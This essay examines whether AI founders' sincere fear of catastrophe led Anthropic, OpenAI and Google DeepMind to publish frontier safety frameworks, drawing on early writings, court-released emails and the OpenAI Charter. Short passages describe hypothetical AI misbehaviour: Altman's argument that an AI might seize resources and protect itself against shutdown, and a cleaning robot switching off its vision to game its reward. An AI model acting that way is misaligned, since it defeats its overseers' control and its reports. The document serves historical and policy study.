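# Did sincere belief in extreme risk lead AI labs to publish catastrophic-risk frameworks?

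## The hypothesis and the three safety frameworks

In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer of advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Three competing companies published the first such frameworks within eight months, though no law required them to. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

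The frameworks cover disasters that had not happened, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help or an AI system escaping human control. The companies wrote these rules voluntarily, but much of the pressure to address injuries to their own users has come from plaintiffs and legislatures. Families have sued AI companies over suicides and self-harm that followed conversations with chatbots, and legislators in Illinois and other states have drafted bills on when developers should be liable for harm.

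One explanation is that the founders and staff of these labs sincerely believed extreme danger was coming and acted on that belief. Critics find this too charitable and point to commercial and political motives that could have produced the same documents.

### How the frameworks work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the basic idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, and designs tests to detect it. The company also decides in advance which safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others stop customers from misusing the model. Until then, the company has no further obligations,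 so people who disagree about whether the danger will ever arrive can sign the same document.

Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, and the latest entry in its public log is version 3.3, of 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). For more than two years, its central promise was that the company would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, as version 2.2 restated (Anthropic, 2025). One threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards against theft and misuse. To prevent misuse, it planned to limit who got which kind of access, filter questions and answers automatically, run slower monitoring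 in the background, and quickly fix any way around these measures that people found. Its security plans included fake model weights as bait for intruders.

According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), an outside comparison of the three policies, Anthropic has since had to apply the rule, treating a model as over a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely below it. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards for that reason. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It dropped its promise to stop scaling up models if safeguards fell behind, and it added published safety goals and reports on the risk from its models. The newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a table of thresholds and matching safeguards under its recommendations for the whole industry.

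OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was becoming more careful as its systems came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly any mental task a person can. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must tighten its security controls and have working safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. An internal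 committee of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, or could carry out the whole engineering process itself. OpenAI is then to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

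OpenAI is now changing this framework because its models have started to reach the upper thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that it had put its strictest security controls on work with them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In late September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer rules for training.

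Google DeepMind dates version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024 and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. For a model at this level, Google DeepMind recommends security that protects against insiders and well-funded criminals as well as ordinary thieves. It also withholds external release until an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

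These commitments are looser than they look. Google DeepMind can take into account that a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. It also argues that its security recommendations have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but finds the update's governance section thin, and says the company still relies mostly on its own judgment.

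### What the frameworks leave to other policies

All three documents address catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or damage on a comparable scale from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Present harm is injury that AI products are already said to cause to identifiable people, such as self-harm after a chatbot conversation. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

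OpenAI's figures exclude present harm from its framework almost by definition, because a chatbot that contributes to one death falls far below the threshold. The company also requires the outcome to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools of 2021. These exclusions are weak evidence that the labs neglect their users, since OpenAI states that its other safety work deals with lesser harms, and Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's other policies. Better evidence would be how the labs treat users and which laws they support or oppose.

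### The belief hypothesis and its rivals

The explanation from belief starts with what can be called sincere mission belief: the view, held by a lab's founders or staff for its own sake, that advanced AI could cause extreme harm and that their lab exists to prevent it. As an account of why the frameworks exist, it combines three claims that people often run together:

- The founders held the belief when they set up their labs.
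- The people who drafted the frameworks in 2023 and 2024 held it too.
- The belief caused publication, in the sense that without it the labs would have published nothing, or something much later or much weaker.

Each claim can be true while another is false. A founder may have feared AI in 2015 but had other priorities by 2023. A worried researcher may write a careful draft that an executive approves because a minister asked for something like it. Everyone involved may have been sincere, and the company would have published anyway. The causal claim is the hardest to establish because early essays and private letters can show what people believed but not, by themselves, what the company would have done if they had believed otherwise.

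Other companies offer a rough check on whether a belief in catastrophe was needed. By METR's count, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. The twelve include Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA, neither founded to prevent an AI disaster, so a company can publish a framework without a founding belief in catastrophe. This weakens the claim that belief was necessary, though only a little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they published theirs before there was an agreement to sign. Law has since made the check less useful. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document showing how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework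 as its foundation. Anthropic (2026) was still calling its RSP voluntary in February 2026, but a company that publishes such a document today reveals much less about its motives than one that did so in 2023.

Four rival explanations recur. The labs may have wanted to head off regulation by showing governments that they could police themselves. They may have been marketing, since needing safeguards against mass murder implies that a product is powerful. They may have needed to keep staff who were themselves afraid and could easily find work elsewhere. Or they may have made the promises because they were easy to make, tied to thresholds that no model was then near. The last explanation is not a motive, but it makes any motive easier to act on, so even a mild wish to look responsible might have been enough.

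### Four predictions

If sincere belief in extreme risk was behind the frameworks, there should be other evidence of that belief. It should appear before there was money to gain from it (timing), and in private as well as in public (privacy). The believers should have accepted real losses because of it (cost). It should also show in their other policies about harm, including policies on who pays (breadth). The rival explanations predict different evidence.

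| Explanation | Timing | Privacy | Cost | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Fear comes before revenue | Same fear in private papers | Losses accepted, even unseen ones | Support for binding rules on catastrophe at least |
| Heading off regulation | Frameworks appear as laws approach | Private talk of legislators | No more than the law would have cost | Opposition to binding rules and liability |
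| Marketing | Alarm rises around launches and fundraising | Private talk of customers and investors | Only losses that customers notice | Indifference, unless harm hurts sales |
| Keeping staff | Frameworks follow resignations or hiring drives | Fear among staff, calculation among executives | Whatever keeps employees content | Follows what employees care about |
| Cheap promises | Any time while thresholds are distant | No strong fear needed | Promises weaken as thresholds come near | Resistance to duties that bite now |

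Much of the available evidence fits every explanation in the table. A frightened founder and a clever marketing department would both warn the public that AI could be dangerous, so public warnings are weak evidence for any one explanation. Publication dates also do little to distinguish belief from a wish to forestall laws, because the frameworks appeared while governments were taking up the subject. The need to keep staff is even harder to distinguish from belief, because the two explanations partly overlap. If executives published a framework only because their researchers were afraid, sincere belief did cause publication, but it was the researchers' belief, not the founders'.

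The best way to tell the explanations apart is to see what a lab does when a model nears a threshold and the safeguard would mean delaying a release or losing a contract. Until then, sincere and insincere people will make the same promises. The range of harms a lab takes responsibility for is the least useful test. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone alive may honestly regard a chatbot lawsuit as a small matter, and a lab that thinks catastrophe likely has more reason than most to fear liability. Support for strict rules would be good evidence of belief, but opposition to liability is only weak evidence against it.

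Motives can also be mixed, a problem researchers have faced in studying companies that adopt voluntary environmental policies. Pratima Bansal and Kendall Roth, in *Why Companies Go Green* (2000), used interviews and other material from 53 firms in Britain and Japan to distinguish three motives: competitiveness, legitimation (the wish to satisfy rules and expectations) and a sense of ecological responsibility. They sorted these partly by the actions associated with each. Saving energy and green advertising went with competitiveness, audits and environmental committees with legitimation, and a less profitable green product line with responsibility. By that standard, a safety framework, with its tests and review committees, seems to fit legitimation. It could still reflect sincere belief, since a committed person inside a company often has to work through such committees. A lab's less profitable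 choices would be better evidence of belief.

Governments have had to decide how far to rely on voluntary promises, and a company's motive helps predict whether it will keep them. A promise that rests on fear of catastrophe should survive when legislation stalls and rivals catch up, while one made to forestall legislation should lapse once the threat of legislation has passed. Motive does not settle whether a framework is any good, since a cynical company's framework may protect people and a sincere company's may fail. Nobody can see into a founder's head, but courts regularly judge intent from letters, dates and what a person stood to gain, and a similar inference is possible here.

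## The founders' early writings on AI risk

Several people who founded AI labs, or later shaped their policies, wrote about AI risk between 2008 and 2016, years before any of the labs sold a chatbot. The dates of these writings help test the claim that the safety frameworks were marketing, and that AI companies took up the subject of catastrophe in 2023 because they had chatbots to sell. The writers differed considerably in their views and in what they stood to gain.

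### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has the longest record. Around 2001, as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and came to expect a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He went back to university to study AI, and his 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize. He still held to the 2028 forecast when TIME interviewed him in 2023.

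Most of Legg's thesis is mathematics about how to define and measure intelligence in machines. He discussed danger only in the last three pages of the main text, after several pages arguing that such machines were possible. The brain, he wrote, is a physical machine with severe limits. Signals travel about 4 million times faster in a microchip than in a nerve fibre, and a computer can fill a building, so human intelligence is unlikely to be the upper limit. He argued that once somebody demonstrated a truly general machine, somebody would soon build a bigger one, and that a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successors. Since humans dominate other animals through intelligence, whatever surpassed them would hold enormous power, which might bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Legg argued that nobody could rule this out, though he did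 not predict it, and that people who waited until it looked likely would have no time left to think it through.

Legg had little to gain by writing this in 2008. He noted that the topic was almost taboo among researchers, who thought it belonged in science fiction. He later regularly raised the risks of AGI with job applicants at DeepMind to see how they reacted, and told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

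Legg kept returning to the subject of AI risk. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. On the last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s very powerful computers would be cheap, researchers would have strong algorithms for training deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI, and the most promising groups would get time on the largest supercomputers. He expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such AI safe.

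In a blog post the same year, Legg discussed what to do about it. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that had long warned of the danger, seemed to him to want one centrally coordinated project to build a provably safe design. He thought this almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several teams and dropping those that stalled. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, and once a team made serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. The later frameworks resemble this plan in leaving the heavy safety work until a system is becoming dangerous. But it was also a plan for building AGI, and within a year or so Legg had a company trying to do so.

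Legg's best-known statement dates from 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and Google's purchase was more than two years away. Answering written questions from an interviewer from LessWrong, a website whose members discuss reasoning and AI risk, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction, he replied that extinction would probably come eventually, and that what mattered was whether it came soon after human-level AI. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he doubted anybody had a good estimate. These figures are not his overall odds that AI would kill everyone, because the question assumed that the AI had been badly made.

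The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He also feared that once companies and governments took the issue seriously, they might panic in secret and start an arms race.

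An executive has no obvious commercial reason to tell a niche website that success in his field could kill everyone, so the interview is good evidence of sincerity. It also shows how the fear could justify going ahead, because if people cannot make AGI safe until they understand it better, a worried person has a reason to help create it. Understanding a design is not the same as building it, but people at a company founded to build AGI can easily confuse the two.

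Early investors do not seem to have rewarded fear of AI. DeepMind raised £2m at the start, £1.4m of it from Peter Thiel, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. In 2009 Thiel had told an audience that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake people, taking too long to arrive. Exaggerating the danger would therefore have been a poor way for Legg to please Thiel, although a shared belief that AGI was coming probably helped.

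Legg later told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had worried about AGI safety well before DeepMind existed, and the writings from 2008 and 2009 support this. Around 2013, DeepMind hired its first safety researcher, who agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. Legg also conceded that DeepMind had sped up AI development, though he thought much of the progress would have come soon anyway.

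### Demis Hassabis

Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said less on record about AI risk and was much calmer about it. In *Google's Intelligence Designer*, a magazine profile from 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, he said that AI had "huge potential to be amazing for humanity" and talked about curing disease. Google had set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. Business Insider quoted Hassabis saying that Google needed to be "cognizant of" this, and that "we're still playing Atari games currently", a reference to the video games DeepMind used to train its software. Two years later, he told Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about" and that the board was more about getting everyone up to speed.

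He did sign one public document, an open letter from early 2015 that called for work to make AI robust and beneficial. Many AI researchers signed it, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed Hassabis, Legg and the third DeepMind founder, Mustafa Suleyman, among the signatories. The letter was broad, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse the worry about losing control of AI.

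Hassabis's remarks do not establish whether he was indifferent to the risk or driven by fear of it, since he may have been deeply worried about the distant future while seeing no danger in Atari games. They are more useful as evidence of Google's commercial interest. In 2014 and 2016 a Google executive had reason to reassure the public, and Hassabis did so. A colleague who talked about extinction in those years was acting against the company's interest, which makes Legg's earlier candour more convincing.

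### Sam Altman's two posts

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, when he published two blog posts about AI in late February and early March 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

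Altman argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. Programmers give a learning system something to optimise, which he called a fitness function, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including resources that people need to live. A machine might remove people with no more ill will than people feel towards bacteria when they wash their hands. Staying in existence would also help it towards most goals, so it might try to protect itself even if nobody had asked it to. As a student at Stanford's AI lab, Altman had learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. He thought nobody could say when such a machine would arrive, but he warned that progress might look slow and then become very fast. Many people agreed that such a machine would be dangerous and then dismissed it as impossible or very far off, which he called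 "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for further reading.

In the second post, Altman wanted the US government, and every other government, to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and he thought the United States would need a new agency for it. Regulators would look for groups training such systems, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. The first superhuman system would have to operate under rules against harming humanity. Groups that complied would receive generous research funding, especially for safety. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement much of this,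 and he doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors.

The checkpoint Altman proposed in 2015 is in effect a capability threshold, and it came more than eight years before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. This is the closest link between any founder's early writing and his company's later policy. The biggest difference is that Altman's plan relied on governments to enforce the rule, while OpenAI's framework leaves enforcement to the company's own leadership and board.

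The dates are weaker evidence of sincerity for Altman than for Legg. Altman first emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI lab in May 2015, about three months after the first post. Musk had recently promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, so an argument that AI might end humanity was likely to appeal to him in a way it would not have appealed to Thiel. The posts also contained the start of a case for founding a lab. Altman wrote that good regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because so much depended on what happened with the first superhuman system. Anyone who accepts that and counts himself among the good guys has a reason to try to build that system first.

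Soon afterwards Altman repeated his fears at a conference. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reproduces press reports of his remarks. He said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were president he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The joke about great companies makes it hard to classify his motives as either sincere or commercial, since he was open about both.

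Altman probably meant what he wrote. His posts go further than fundraising required, and few investors publicly call for a new regulator of their own industry. But the proposals required no sacrifice from him at the time. He thought superhuman AI was probably still decades away, and he wanted rules that would slow innovation as little as possible.

### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, later an architect of Anthropic's RSP, began as a sceptic. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and that year met people who were worried about AI. He found the subject fascinating but assumed that if the danger were real, the relevant experts would say so. In GiveWell (2011), the record of an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, he doubted that a machine would suddenly become far more capable than everyone else. He expected people working with computers to surpass human ability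 in any field before a computer did so alone. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, arguing among other things that future AI might work as a tool that gives advice rather than an agent pursuing its own goals.

*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, explains how his view changed. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and learned that most of their colleagues had no strong counterargument, because they had not thought about the question or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. He expected those researchers to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's book, and was surprised when it was well received and the critics' objections struck him as weak. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. By then he also doubted his own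 argument about tools, since the methods making fast progress seemed better suited to building agents.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that the risks of AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016, and a larger "bet" than any of its other causes, though not necessarily in money. His change of view is some of the strongest evidence of sincerity in the early record. He moved slowly, against a position he had defended in print, and gave reasons that others could check. His job was also to give money away, so he had no investors to impress.

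GiveWell's page of August 2015, which sets out what he and his colleagues thought at the time, is far more cautious than Altman's posts. GiveWell divided the danger into loss of control over an advanced system and deliberate misuse, for example as a weapon or a means of social control. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and it listed reasons why loss of control might never happen, such as the possibility that narrower systems would change the world first. It argued for acting because the stakes were large and hardly anyone was working on the problem.

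GiveWell disagreed outright with Altman on regulation, calling advocacy for new rules premature because nobody yet understood the risks or the options well. It also considered whether funding the field might accidentally lead to bad regulation, and guessed that the opposite was more likely. If computer scientists seemed to be paying attention to the risks, "this would decrease the perceived need for regulation". Critics suspect the labs of seeking nearly the same effect with their frameworks. GiveWell offered this prediction as reassurance about a side effect, and nothing on the page suggests that reducing regulation was the purpose. Still, the same people could believe in the danger and be glad that their work might keep regulators away, so evidence for one motive does not count against the other.

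### Dario Amodei and "Concrete Problems"

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, advised GiveWell's researchers when they wrote that page. He had already debated the subject with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of a meeting at which he, Karnofsky and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt questioned the institute's staff. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky held that developers had to design an AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei said that engineers could not see exactly what a modern image-recognition system was doing inside, but he was sceptical that an AI built with such methods "would necessarily be dangerous". By 2015 he was telling GiveWell that the use of advanced AI in military strategy, where one country's progress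 might upset nuclear deterrence, could be among the most serious and least studied risks.

His best-known early work on safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is much less dramatic. It is about accidents, meaning harm that a machine learning system does because its designers gave it the wrong goal or trained it carelessly. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It has to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask somebody about every object. While it learns, it should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory. For each of these five problems, the paper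 proposes experiments that researchers could run straight away.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues deliberately set extinction aside. Most public discussion had focused on superintelligent machines, but they thought that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They placed Bostrom and MIRI in a "futurist community" whose work had so far had little to do with modern systems. They also wrote that research on privacy, fairness and the abuse of AI was urgent.

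Amodei may not have been very worried about extinction in 2016, or he may have been presenting a larger worry in terms that his colleagues would accept. The GiveWell page supports the second reading. It records that a year earlier Amodei and Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, had recommended research on teaching machines human values, making their decisions easier to understand, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. GiveWell presented that work as a way to reduce risks that included loss of control. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper, covers some of the same ground, but its example is a cleaning robot, while GiveWell's was an extremely powerful agent. In milder terms than GiveWell's, it describes its approach as useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

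On either reading, the early concern went beyond extinction. Amodei and his co-authors cared about small accidents both in themselves and because they could reduce public trust in AI. The later frameworks leave out nearly all such concerns. A reader who knew only the 2016 paper would have expected the frameworks to cover unreliable products, not to set thresholds for biological weapons.

### One circle of people

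These writers did not form their views independently. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety. Altman thanked Amodei and Karnofsky for reading drafts of his posts, especially Amodei. Amodei and colleagues thanked Legg and Karnofsky, along with Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a future co-founder of Anthropic. Bostrom's book influenced Altman and Karnofsky within a few months of each other. The writers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence about AI than if each had reached his view alone. It is still nearly as strong as evidence of their sincerity, since people often adopt sincere beliefs from their friends. Their agreement also helps explain why three competing companies published such similar documents.

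The early writings also come disproportionately from the founders who liked to write, so the fears of Legg or Altman cannot be attributed to everyone who later had to approve a framework. Sutskever, Brockman and Kaplan appear in the acknowledgements of other people's work, which shows that they took part in the discussion but reveals little about what they believed.

Legg published his concern about AI risk fifteen years before 2023, when it was more likely to embarrass him than to help him, and Karnofsky became concerned despite his own earlier arguments. AI companies therefore did not invent the fear in 2023 to sell products. It is much less clear whether the fear caused the frameworks. The main difficulty is that DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, published last of the three labs. If early belief were enough, it should have published first, because Legg's fear was the oldest and best documented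 in the industry.

Sincere belief could reasonably explain why the frameworks did not appear until 2023. In 2009 Legg had planned to keep safety work in the background until some team made serious progress, and for most of the next fourteen years no model came near a dangerous level. The founders may have been afraid all along and acted only when models improved. But better models also brought paying customers and government attention, so the rival explanations fit the 2023 timing as well. Fear of AI had already led Legg to help found a company to build AGI, and Altman helped found another within a year of writing that superhuman AI might end humanity.

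## Founding documents, private emails and notes

People who believe their own public warnings should repeat them in private. Outsiders can check this in detail only for OpenAI, because its files came out in court after Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the lawsuit and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Most went to or from Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk already feared AI, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to sound worried, even in private.

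### The OpenAI emails

Sam Altman first emailed Musk about a lab on 25 May 2015, writing that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, staff would be paid like those at a successful start-up, and the project would support all regulation.

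Altman's position on regulation in the email matches the blog posts, but his strategy goes further. He had now decided that somebody he trusted should build AI first, and he named Google as the competitor to beat. His fear of AI is hard to separate from his rivalry with Google. If AI were harmless, the world would have less reason to care whether Google built it first, though a competitor might still care a great deal.

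On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to Altman the safest version of the future. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation governed by five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and Altman, would own the technology. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk agreed to all of it.

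Altman was also thinking about publicity. He and Musk had a letter about regulation in mind, and Altman wanted to hold it back until the lab was running. His accompanying message would say that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He had already published his ideas about constraints in March, before the lab existed, but he was willing to present the concern in whatever order would win more support.

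The closest thing to a safety framework in the emails is a rule Altman proposed on 20 November, three weeks before the launch. The bylaws would require OpenAI to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Like the Preparedness Framework eight years later, the rule would have put a check between building a dangerous system and releasing it, but it had no tests and left the board to recognise the danger. Musk's reply dealt only with the corporate structure, and the published emails do not show whether the rule reached the bylaws. The proposal is better evidence of belief than a warning to the press, because Altman was offering to restrict his own lab in a document that few outsiders would read, even if Musk was a donor likely to approve.

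As the launch approached, the founders' emails focused on recruitment. Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted an announcement that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk called attracting talent "the whole point of this release" and wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. The draft opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman exchanged promised wide benefits and warned against concentrating AI in a few hands, but did not mention extinction. If the founders had seen fear mainly as advertising, they would probably have used it in those drafts.

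On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits massive counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He reported that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The mission was already helping OpenAI hire for less money. Ilya Sutskever, its most prized recruit, had turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to the New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They argue that Altman recruited by appealing to fear. The scientists best able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, and by several people's account he told them he was as scared as they were. The suggestion that he used fear as a pitch may be unfair to Altman, who had published his fears before he had a lab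 to staff. But even on the reporters' reading, the pitch worked only because the researchers were sincerely afraid.

In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, and sent him an essay on the subject. Sutskever explained the essay's argument to his colleagues: if AI improves very suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

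OpenAI's public position was close to what its founders said in private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that OpenAI might eventually hold back a dangerous technology. He gave safety as a reason to limit openness but left out recruitment as a reason to practise it. So the founders did not invent their fear for outsiders, but they presented their motives as purer than they were.

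### The Charter and the merge-and-assist clause

By the end of January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman replied with a long plan for expansion, in which he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI must do its best to remain a nonprofit and do more work on controlling AI than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. He also wanted OpenAI to say that it would not destroy the world in a race to the finish. Brockman seems to have thought the danger was real and that being seen to care about it was an advantage.

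In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

As written, this promise could require a bigger sacrifice than anything in the later frameworks, because OpenAI might have to give up the contest it was founded to win, not just delay a model. However, the Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to building AGI, and it gives no outsider a right to enforce the clause. OpenAI made the promise somewhat firmer in 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them capped returns. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent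 to Musk, investors and employees had to sign agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes, and OpenAI would be willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing.

Altman had also sent Musk the Charter a week before publication, with the clause in almost its final wording. That is weak evidence of private belief, since he always meant the text for the public. Dario Amodei's notes are more useful. Amodei helped write the Charter, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, and he kept more than 200 pages of notes on his time at OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz drew on these notes in The New Yorker in April 2026. Tech Brew, summarising their article, reports that the notes show Amodei pushing for the clause.

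*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the New Yorker's account of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to the list. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this.

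Amodei now runs a competitor and has every reason to present his departure from OpenAI as a matter of principle. But he ranked his demands in 2019, before Anthropic existed, in an internal negotiation that no customer would hear about. He chose to defend the clause that would have required OpenAI to give up the most, so the episode is some of the best evidence that one future founder meant what he said. The evidence about Altman is less clear. He may not have cared about the clause, or he may have cared but needed Microsoft's money more. He may also not have followed the contract closely, though a chief executive would normally know whether his main investor could veto a merger. Even with a veto over mergers in place, OpenAI could still drop out of a race or share its research with a rival, so part of the promise survived.

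Another provision of the same partnership worked in the opposite direction. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison (2026), who followed the wording over the years until the provision apparently ended in April 2026. OpenAI's negotiators thus took the prospect of AGI seriously enough to plan for it in a contract. The term protected OpenAI's mission against an investor, but it would also have been valuable to OpenAI as a business.

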